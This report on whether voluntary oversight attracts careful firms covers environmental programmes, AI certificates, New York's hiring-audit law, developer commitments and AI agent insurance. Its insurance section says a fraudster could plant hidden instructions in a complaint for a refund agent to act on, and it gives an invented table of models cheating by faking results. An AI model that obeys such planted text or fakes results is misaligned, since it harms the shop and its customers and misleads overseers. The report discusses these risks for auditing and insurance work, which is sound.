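Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and found that they joined to gain public recognition and avoid future legal and regulatory costs. After correcting for the kind of company that joined, they concluded that the programme had significantly reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. The programme also lowered participants' current return on investment, which suggests that they spent money on it, but raised their expected long-run profits.

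Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found instead that the programme had generally not reduced releases. She left out two of the 17 chemicals, which damage the ozone layer, because US law was already phasing them out and participants would have had to cut them anyway. She weighted the others by their effect on health.

Vidovic and Khanna also found no effect, using an unusual comparison among 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies. Some plants had written to EPA to make their own commitments, while others had left it to head office. The plants that made their own commitments were larger polluters, and they did not cut their releases any more than the others did.

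This is weaker evidence against the programme than it seems. A company that has promised EPA a reduction can make it at whichever plant is cheapest to clean up, whether or not that plant's manager wrote a letter. The programme might therefore have improved both groups of plants, in which case comparing them would not reveal its effect. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, looked at individual plants and found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants. The estimated effect was smaller when they used company-level participation data, probably because those data count every plant as a participant if its owner signed up. In an earlier version of the work, which Vidovic and Khanna discuss, the comparison group also included plants whose owners had never joined.

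(There are two Khannas in this dispute. Madhu Khanna worked on the two studies that found an effect, and Neha Khanna on the one with Vidovic that did not.)

The evidence on 33/50 is therefore split, and the threat of regulation makes it harder to interpret. Some companies probably cut their releases because they feared that EPA would issue stricter rules if the voluntary programme failed. That fear would have affected non-participants too, so comparing them with participants would miss its effect.

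### Certified plants

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. A certified plant must have a policy, targets, trained staff and regular internal reviews, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. An outside certifier visits the plant to check that this management system exists and works, returns regularly, and can withdraw the certificate.

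In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel (2006) studied thousands of US factories and found that those with better environmental records were more likely to get certified. He then matched certified factories with similar uncertified ones and found that the certified ones improved more afterwards. The designer of a voluntary scheme would hope for both results.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,700 US facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they studied more than 3,000 large sources of air pollution and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others, after allowing for earlier emissions and violations. They argue that the certificate's good reputation with outsiders makes it worthwhile for a plant to take measures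 it would not otherwise have paid for.

Certified plants might have improved even without the certificate, and this is hard to rule out. A manager who has already decided to modernise a plant may get it certified at the same time, since much of the paperwork overlaps. Matching plants on past records does not solve this, because the decision to modernise does not appear in them.

Certified companies also don't all follow the standard equally closely. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified companies in China chose how closely to comply, based partly on how much their customers cared, whether those customers monitored them, and what the customers would do about a breach. Some customers were evidently doing checks that the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

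### Companies that report themselves

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds its own violation, reports it promptly, fixes it and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The policy resembles AI incident reporting more closely than the other schemes do, and a report is just as ambiguous a sign of how careful a company is.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, so the companies that came forward were not simply the most conscientious ones.

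*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better with regulations than similar facilities that had not. Regulators also inspected them less, which could explain the first result, because fewer inspections would normally find fewer violations. But an earlier version of the research, *Coming Clean…and Cleaning Up?*, also found a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution, such as spills. Spills can show up in a factory's yearly report of its releases without an inspector's visit, so the improvement seems to be real.

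In that earlier version, facilities with good compliance records clearly improved, while those with poor records did not. A regulator that rewards every self-reported violation equally would therefore relax its scrutiny of some facilities that haven't changed. Responsible Care members also had fewer planned inspections, although the evidence suggests they were reducing their pollution more slowly than other companies.

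### Did outside checks attract better companies?

The four schemes differ in several ways that might explain who joined.

| Scheme | Who checked conduct | What outsiders could see | Penalty for failing | Who joined | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Membership, plus releases reported by law | Expulsion, never used | Larger and dirtier companies | Pollution no better, perhaps worse; accidents possibly fell |
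| 33/50 | Nobody, though releases were public by law | Participants' names, plus releases reported by law | None | Large polluters, whom EPA invited first | Disputed |
| ISO 14001 | A certifier that the company hires | The certificate, plus releases many plants report by law | Loss of the certificate | Cleaner factories | Pollution and compliance improved |
| EPA Audit Policy | The company, then EPA | Some details of settlements | Loss of the reduced fine | Facilities under recent enforcement pressure | Compliance improved, mainly at facilities with good records |

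In the comparison of ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, the programme with outside checks attracted better-performing companies. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a more direct comparison, by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 US companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirty companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

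That makes sense, since a company that expects expulsion has little to gain from joining. But four programmes is a small sample, and they differed in industry, cost and the kind of harm involved. Lenox himself calls the explanation speculation.

Publishing results did not keep large polluters out of the 33/50 programme, where anyone could look up a participant's releases. They had no reason to stay out, because the programme asked them to improve and did not require them to be clean already. That was a sensible choice for reducing pollution, but it made participation less informative about how clean a company was.

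The cost of meeting a standard probably matters as well. A well-run factory can meet ISO 14001 cheaply, just as a deployer that already keeps clean logs can cheaply meet a monitoring standard. A company could meet Responsible Care's codes without spending much, even though they looked demanding, because it graded itself.

### Adding a certifier to Responsible Care

In 2002 the chemical industry answered criticism of its programme by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to get outside certification. King and Lenox had hoped such a change would help tell clean companies from dirty ones, and King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes often use third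 parties to check compliance.

This is a better test of outside checks than a comparison between programmes, because the industry and most of the members stayed the same. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 members' and non-members' plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

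Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a moderate improvement. Both studies also measured how certification affected members' conduct, so they don't show whether it changed which companies wanted to join, which King and Lenox had also hoped for. Still, the two studies make it hard to argue that ISO 14001 worked simply because an outsider checked compliance.

The American Chemistry Council, formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association, still runs the programme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The 6% figure has no comparison group, so other chemical companies could have achieved larger or smaller cuts.

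One possible reason for the weak results is that a certifier of a management system checks whether a company has procedures for reducing pollution, and a company can have these without reducing its pollution much. Another is that the company usually chooses and pays the certifier.

### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much that matters. The state required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants with very high readings risked closure, so an auditor who reported such readings was unlikely to be hired again.

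In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants carried on as before.

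Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles in smoke. Independent engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

These figures suggest that passing an audit revealed little about whether a plant was over the limit. Suppose every plant that failed really was over the limit. Then out of 100 plants, 7 failed, and 52 of the 93 that passed were over the limit too. A plant picked at random had a 59% chance of being over the limit, and a plant that had passed its audit had a 56% chance.

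Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reduction.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses for accuracy mattered most. The audits were also compulsory, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about who volunteers. But if companies can buy a pass from an auditor of their choice, careless companies can get one about as easily as careful ones, and a voluntary audit no longer distinguishes between them. The refund shop's equivalent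 of Gujarat's new system would be an insurer that assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee, and sent someone else to repeat a sample of the tests.

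## Who has joined voluntary AI oversight so far?

Companies that join voluntary AI schemes tend to look good in the documents they publish, but nobody has shown that their AI does less harm than other companies' AI. Most of the evidence is about developers, whose public promises researchers have scored in detail. The best evidence on deployers comes from a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software. The law works much like a voluntary scheme because each employer decides whether it is covered. Few employers published an audit, and some paid for one but kept the results private.

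### Certificates

A deployer that wants to show it is careful can apply for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, calls for policies, risk assessments and regular reviews but sets no maximum error rate. It follows the same approach as the environmental standard ISO 14001. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has an employee of that company as its lead author.

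The best-known certificate holders are companies that sell AI. Amazon's cloud business announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Sellers have a commercial reason to get certified, since a software firm has to persuade hundreds of shops to trust its refund agent, while a shop's customers rarely ask what standard the agent meets. A shop can therefore run a certified product without ever having been checked itself.

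We don't know whether certified companies were already safer. Toffel could check this for ISO 14001 because US factories had to report their pollution anyway. No such law makes companies report how often their AI agents pay the wrong person, so only the company and perhaps its insurer can see its earlier record. A list of certificate holders also leaves out companies that failed, gave up halfway or never applied.

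Businesses probably differ enough in how well they manage AI risk for a good certificate to distinguish between them. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. In another survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the underwriters may well be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider which standards a customer has been audited against. This will help only if the audited customers are safer.

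### An audit law with a way out

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use certain hiring software in the city unless it has been audited for bias and they give the required notices. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer then posts a summary on its website.

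The law covers software only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by the software's score therefore has to publish an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score the same weight as an interview does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

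For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists who worked with the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers had published audit reports or notices telling applicants about the software. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. The share with an audit was similar among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 of which had posted one.

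Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, emailed the employers to check whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but chose not to use it for jobs in New York. This complies with the law and may protect applicants in the city, but it means the company's software never gets a public audit.

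While 5% of employers posted an audit, the share that complied with the law is unknown. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it would rather not show. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

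This is also why unravelling fails here. Grossman's buyers know that the seller could have counted the apples, but a job applicant who finds no audit does not know whether the employer has a tool to audit, so an employer with a biased tool can pass for one with no tool.

### Audits that employers kept private

The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the software and still comply.

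Wright and colleagues collected 13 different audit reports (some employers had posted the same one). The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors told the researchers that, in their experience, many tools, and perhaps most, break this rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

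The figures "nine in 386" and "perhaps most" count different things, so comparing them doesn't show that employers hid nearly all the bad results. A report contains about 30 ratios, one for each group and combination of groups, and a single low ratio is enough for a tool to break the rule. The nine low ratios could in principle come from nine of the 13 reports. The auditors' statement that clients withheld audits is better evidence of selection than the ratios are, though it comes from a small number of people and nobody knows how many audits are missing.

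An employer with poor audit results has a financial incentive to withhold them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year. A discrimination case brought by applicants or a federal agency could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help them bring it. Wright and colleagues mention one employer that had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and had taken it down before their study began. The employer did not reply when asked why, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the software.

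Some employers published audits even though they thought New York's law did not require it. One attached a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, its tool was not covered. When Groves and colleagues searched for audits soon after the law took effect, five of the 19 they found came from software vendors, which the law does not oblige to publish anything. These vendors are the closest to true volunteers in New York, but they also had products to sell. Their audits are better evidence about the product than about the employers that use it.

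Even a published audit result may be uninformative. The employer picks and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick the rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", but said they would never do so. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed half were women because half the country's population is.

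Missing records can change an audit's result even when nobody is dishonest. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found that many of the tools could break the four-fifths rule once they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women left the question blank and the software rejected them all, the true rate for women is 42 in 120, or 35%, and the ratio is 0.7, below four-fifths.

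Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to handle job applications, according to an industry report they cite. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between 2% and 98% exaggerates how many companies are evading it. Still, the companies with published audits are a small and unusual group.

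### Who the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in 32 posted audits, where city officials had found one. When the state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

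The city reviewed posted audits, so its checks fell on employers that had published something. An employer that posted nothing faced little risk unless an applicant complained, and applicants would have had trouble finding out that the software was being used and getting a complaint to the right office. Employers therefore drew more scrutiny by publishing an audit than by posting nothing. A voluntary AI scheme would have the same flaw if the authorities investigated the incidents that members reported but had no way of finding anyone else's.

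The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. If withholding results becomes riskier, more employers may publish them, and the newcomers' results should on average be worse than those of employers that published when hardly anyone was checking.

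### Early and late signatories

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

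Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%, and companies that signed earlier scored higher.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
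| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

(There is a small error somewhere in the paper, because the individual scores it gives for the September companies average 43%.)

Apple had only a few months before the scoring ended, while both 2023 groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that extra time explains the gap between the 2023 groups, and suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. That would fit the theory that the first to volunteer are those for whom joining is easy. The order may also reflect whom the White House approached first, as EPA began its 33/50 programme with the largest polluters.

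The early signers' higher scores may have more to do with being large developers of advanced models than with eagerness to sign. Six of the seven companies that signed in July belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. These six have the six highest scores, with an average of 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, the same as several companies that signed in September, though a single company is weak evidence.

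### Points for publishing

Companies that join AI safety groups score well on this measure partly because it gives points for membership. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Seven got another for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. That second point adds 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, but the Forum's members score about 34 percentage points higher than the other companies, so direct credit for membership explains no more than a tenth of the gap.

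Credit for publishing probably explains much more, although nobody can say how much. A company that does the work without writing about it gets no credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Some of them may have poor security, while others may keep good security measures private to avoid helping thieves.

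Companies could also earn points too easily. Companies that make no image or audio models got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. The commitments were vague enough that the two people scoring each company at first disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 decisions.

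A large AI company has staff who write model documentation, safety reports and policy posts, just as a large trucking company has staff who contest crashes. Both will have better records than smaller competitors that behave the same way. The White House scores help identify which companies give outsiders something to check, but they are poor evidence about which companies' models are safe.

Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their study can't show that signatories are safer than other companies. They also didn't score these companies before 2023, so the study can't separate what the commitments changed from what the companies would have done anyway. They recommend that future schemes require companies to report which changes they made because of the commitments.

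### Who signed the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law.

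Meta was one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues gave it 66.7%, the same as Amazon. Yet it is also the best-known refuser of the European scheme. The two schemes had different terms. The White House could do nothing to a company that broke its promises, whereas European regulators can use what a signatory tells them, which gives a company more reason to examine the terms carefully before signing.

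A developer that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. This makes a refusal harder to interpret than a driver's refusal of a tracking device. Meta may have had something to hide, or its lawyers may have thought the alternative route was cheaper. xAI's choice is no easier to interpret. It signed only the safety chapter, which a company mainly worried about outsiders examining its safety work would be unlikely to do.

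### Twelve safety frameworks

Companies that join the same scheme can differ widely in how well they plan for risks. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, documents on how they will manage catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

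The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that airlines developed over decades. But a company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most of the companies had left out commitments that a competitor had made. The gap was widest for governance, which covers matters such as who can stop a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on having internal auditors check how they manage risk, a routine practice in other high-risk industries.

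Publishing a framework thus reveals about as little about a company as accepting a tracking device does about a driver. But the car insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied could then use scores from its volunteers' actual driving to tell them apart.

Stelling and colleagues could score only what companies promised, so a developer that promises a lot and ignores it scores higher than one that promises little and does more. Many of the promises are also hard to break, because companies say they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate". Several compare their own risks with those of competitors, so they could still meet their commitments if every developer became more careless. Some companies have also weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why, so a framework that is good when a company joins may not be good a year later.

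A California law, SB-53, now requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework, so having one will be weak evidence that a company volunteers for oversight. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for violating the law, including by breaking the promises in their own frameworks, which gives them some reason to make those promises vague.

### Tests that need no permission

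Better evidence would come from tests that developers cannot decline. Outsiders who examine a developer's internal systems usually do so under a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published. The New York audits show what can result. But anyone can buy access to a released model and test it without the developer's approval.

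Such tests could still mislead if they covered only some of a company's models. Suppose an outsider gives the same tasks to four models and counts how often each one cheats, for instance by faking a result. Developer A has joined every voluntary scheme and developer B has joined none. (The developers and the figures are invented.)

| Invented example | Cheating by its best model | Cheating by its cheap model |
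|---|---|---|
| Developer A, in every scheme | 2% of runs | 40% of runs |
| Developer B, in no scheme | 10% of runs | 15% of runs |

A comparison of only the best models would suggest that joiners are safer, and a comparison of only the cheap ones would suggest the opposite. Total harm depends on which models people use. If customers gave 80% of their tasks to the cheap models, A's models would cheat on about 32% of tasks and B's on 14%.

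One company could produce such different models because a commitment or code binds the company, but separate teams may train its products at different times and for different prices. A cheap model may get less of whatever training discourages cheating. Some promises also leave products out. The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could keep its word while selling a cheap model that the commitments did not cover.

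A customer should ask about the model it plans to use. Anyone studying whether those who join voluntary oversight are safer would have to decide in advance which models count.

Cheating is also just one kind of failure. How often a model cheats on tasks doesn't necessarily show whether it would help someone write malicious code.

### From a model to a refund shop

Even a good test of models would not assess the deployer. The refund shop chooses what its agent can do, how much money it can pay out and who checks the results. If the shop makes these choices badly, a well-behaved model can still do a lot of damage.

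For example, with invented numbers, suppose a careful shop uses a model that makes four wrongful payments per 1,000 refunds. A $100 cap keeps the average wrongful payment to $60, so the shop loses $240. A careless shop uses a better model that makes one wrongful payment per 1,000 refunds, but it has no cap, and that payment is $900. Ranking the shops by their models would put the careless one first, although it loses nearly four times as much.

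The developer's memberships are even less related to the shop's conduct. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Thousands of careful and careless deployers must therefore be using models from the same few developers. Whatever a developer has signed is the same for all of its customers, so it cannot explain why one shop has more incidents than another that uses the same model.

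New York's Local Law 144 puts the audit duty on deployers, but employers usually rent their hiring software, and only the vendor has much of the data an auditor needs. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles for clients trying to comply. Some careful employers may be missing from the published audits because their vendor would not help.

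### Comparisons that nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared incidents at deployers that hold an AI certificate with incidents at similar deployers that don't, where both groups had to record them in the same way. Records from before certification would be the most useful, because they would show whether the deployers that apply were already more careful.

Researchers could score developers that refused a scheme on the same indicators as those that joined, for the years before and after. Public documents from before 2023 still exist, so this would take time but wouldn't require anyone's permission. The scores would still only compare documents, and comparing conduct would require testing many models from joiners and non-joiners, including the cheap ones.

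Auditors in New York already have most of the data needed for a good study of selection. They know which results their clients posted and which they kept private, and could pool the ratios without naming anyone. If the private results were much worse, the comparison would be the first direct measurement of how far AI deployers disclose good results and withhold bad ones. Confidentiality agreements may prevent this, and an auditor who helped expose the pattern might find it harder to win new clients.

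## Would insurance that monitors AI agents attract the careful deployers?

Insurance that monitors AI agents might attract careful deployers, but only if the insurer can use the monitoring data to set fair premiums and careless deployers can still buy cover elsewhere without monitoring. Insurers have seen very few claims involving AI agents, so they cannot yet show that a deployer whose logs show no problems will cost them less. In cyber insurance, the closest existing market, it is still unclear how much insurers have improved their customers' security and how much they have just turned away insecure customers.

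The most detailed proposal is *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout and colleagues expect adverse selection by default, because insurers cannot see how well a deployer manages risk. In their example, two voice agents that offer financial advice may look the same on an application form, even though one has strong filters and staff who step in when needed and the other has neither. They propose measuring each deployer's risk and charging accordingly.

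Many of the authors would gain from such a market. Four work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, says that two of the four co-founded it. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument about adverse selection is standard economics, so these interests matter more for the claims about how well monitoring would work.

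### From a questionnaire to quarterly tests

If the refund shop applied for this kind of policy, the insurer would start by using a questionnaire to ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it pays refunds or only recommends them, and how closely staff supervise it. The insurer would also ask who manages AI risk and whether that person can explain the safeguards.

Under the "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from strangers, seeing private data, and contacting outsiders or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, because it reads complaints, looks up orders and pays out money. A fraudster could write a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the agent would have the power to act on them.

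An auditor then checks the answers. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing, with time in between to fix problems. Deployers that fix them would keep their terms, while the others would pay more or lose their cover. A careless deployer could therefore join by improving.

Testers then give the agent realistic tasks and count its mistakes. This performance evaluation helps the insurer estimate how often the agent will fail. The testers also red-team the agent, which means they try to trick it into doing as much damage as possible, so that the insurer can estimate how bad a failure could be. The insurer would repeat the tests about every three months and the full audit every year.

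The results feed into a pricing formula, which in simplified form is:

premium = (cost per failure × chance of failure per task × number of tasks × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the design of the system, the industry, and the risk that many customers' agents fail at once. Leaving them out, suppose a failure costs $3,000 on average and a shop handles 200,000 refunds a year. If its agent fails once in 10,000 refunds, the expected loss is $60,000, and with a 20% profit margin the premium is $75,000. A more careful shop whose agent fails once in 40,000 refunds would pay $18,750. (These figures are invented.)

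Existing insurers offer smaller discounts than that. Trout and colleagues report premium differences of up to about 40% for nuclear plants, based on engineers' safety reports, and discounts of up to 25% for businesses with excellent cyber security. A 25% discount on $75,000 would leave the careful shop paying $56,250, three times what its risk justifies, so it might reasonably go without insurance.

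Monitoring also gives the insurer evidence for refusing a claim. If the shop promised that a person would approve every large refund and then switched that step off, its logs would show it. The risk of refusal should deter careless deployers more than careful ones, but if the conditions are complicated, a careful shop could also lose a claim over an honest mistake.

### What the model's provider could report

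Frequent audits cost too much for many small businesses. Trout and colleagues therefore expect insurers to turn to model providers, which already hold much of the relevant data. A provider could report whether content filters are on, how much the shop uses the agent, which tools the agent calls and in what order, and how often the provider's safeguards block the shop's requests. Cyber insurers already have similar arrangements with cloud companies.

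Cheap telemetry should attract more deployers, including some that are only moderately safe. Three providers supply most business deployments, so agreements with them could cover much of the market. But deployers that run openly available models on their own servers send no data to a provider. Some may do this to avoid scrutiny, and others, such as hospitals, may do it to protect patient records.

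The data would still need interpretation. If a provider blocks many of a shop's requests, the shop may have set up its agent badly, or it may attract a lot of fraudsters. The provider may not see a payment cap that the shop has built into its own software. When the insurer and the customer disagree about whether the model caused a loss, the provider would be supplying evidence about its own product.

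Usage data are easier to interpret and would improve on the usual proxies for exposure, such as revenue. Trout and colleagues say that, in AIUC's experience with its partners, usage typically jumps when a company moves from a pilot to normal operation. A shop that joined during its pilot could soon be handling many times more refunds for the same premium.

A price based on usage attracts light users, who are not necessarily careful. Suppose two shops both have 5 incidents per million refunds, but one handles 1 million refunds a year and the other 4 million. If an ordinary policy charges both the same, the smaller shop has more to gain from sharing its usage data. The smaller shop has 5 incidents a year and the larger one has 20, although their agents are equally reliable. Anyone comparing shops that opt in with those that don't would therefore need to count incidents per task rather than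 per year.

### Turning an agent's actions into a price

Trout and colleagues want insurers to use agents' traces, which are logs of individual tasks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* works out how to price them. It scores each action on whether it can be undone, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly someone could blame a loss on it. It multiplies the first score by a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero.

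In the paper's worked example, a coding agent has to fix the dates in a company's database. It takes ten actions, eight of which only read or check something. Editing a program scores 0.081. Changing the live database without a trial run scores 0.621. The method combines the average score, 0.070, with the score for the most dangerous part of the task:

0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

A standard S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6 × score)), converts the score of 0.290 into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. A charge for unusually large losses brings the premium for this one task to $12,324. Few customers would pay that, but the insurer could instead require a check before the agent touches the live database, and the method would flag that step in time for the check.

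The price is sensitive to small choices. The example uses only the worst action for the dangerous part, whereas the paper's general formula averages the worst fifth of actions, here two. Averaging those two would lower the chance of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, charging one price per product missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while pricing from traces missed it by $569. But the simulation created each trace from the task's true chance of failure plus random noise, so the traces were bound to be informative. The score did much worse on 5,000 real traces from coding agents. Given one failed task and one successful one, it rated the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

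Refund agents could be harder to score than coding agents. According to the paper, a customer-service agent may fail by doing too little. A refund agent that wrongly turns away an honest customer makes no payment, so its trace could look very safe.

In the paper's simulation of adverse selection, charging everyone the same price leaves the insurer covering mostly financial companies. But the simulated customers differ mainly in what they use agents for, which an insurer could ask about on an application form. The simulation therefore shows the danger of ignoring obvious differences between customers, but it does not show that monitoring would attract the more careful of two similar shops.

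In the paper's tests, stopping risky actions prevented losses, but better pricing did not. On 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing 18.8% of tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The 72% figure depends on assumptions about how much loss each review prevents, and the dollar values come from rules and public incidents because no insurance claims were available. The method is meant only for agents with a fixed role and limited permissions, so it would suit a refund agent better than a general assistant.

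### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

In the driving evidence, safer drivers were more likely to accept tracking from one US insurer. Several features of AI insurance could strengthen, weaken or reverse this pattern among deployers.

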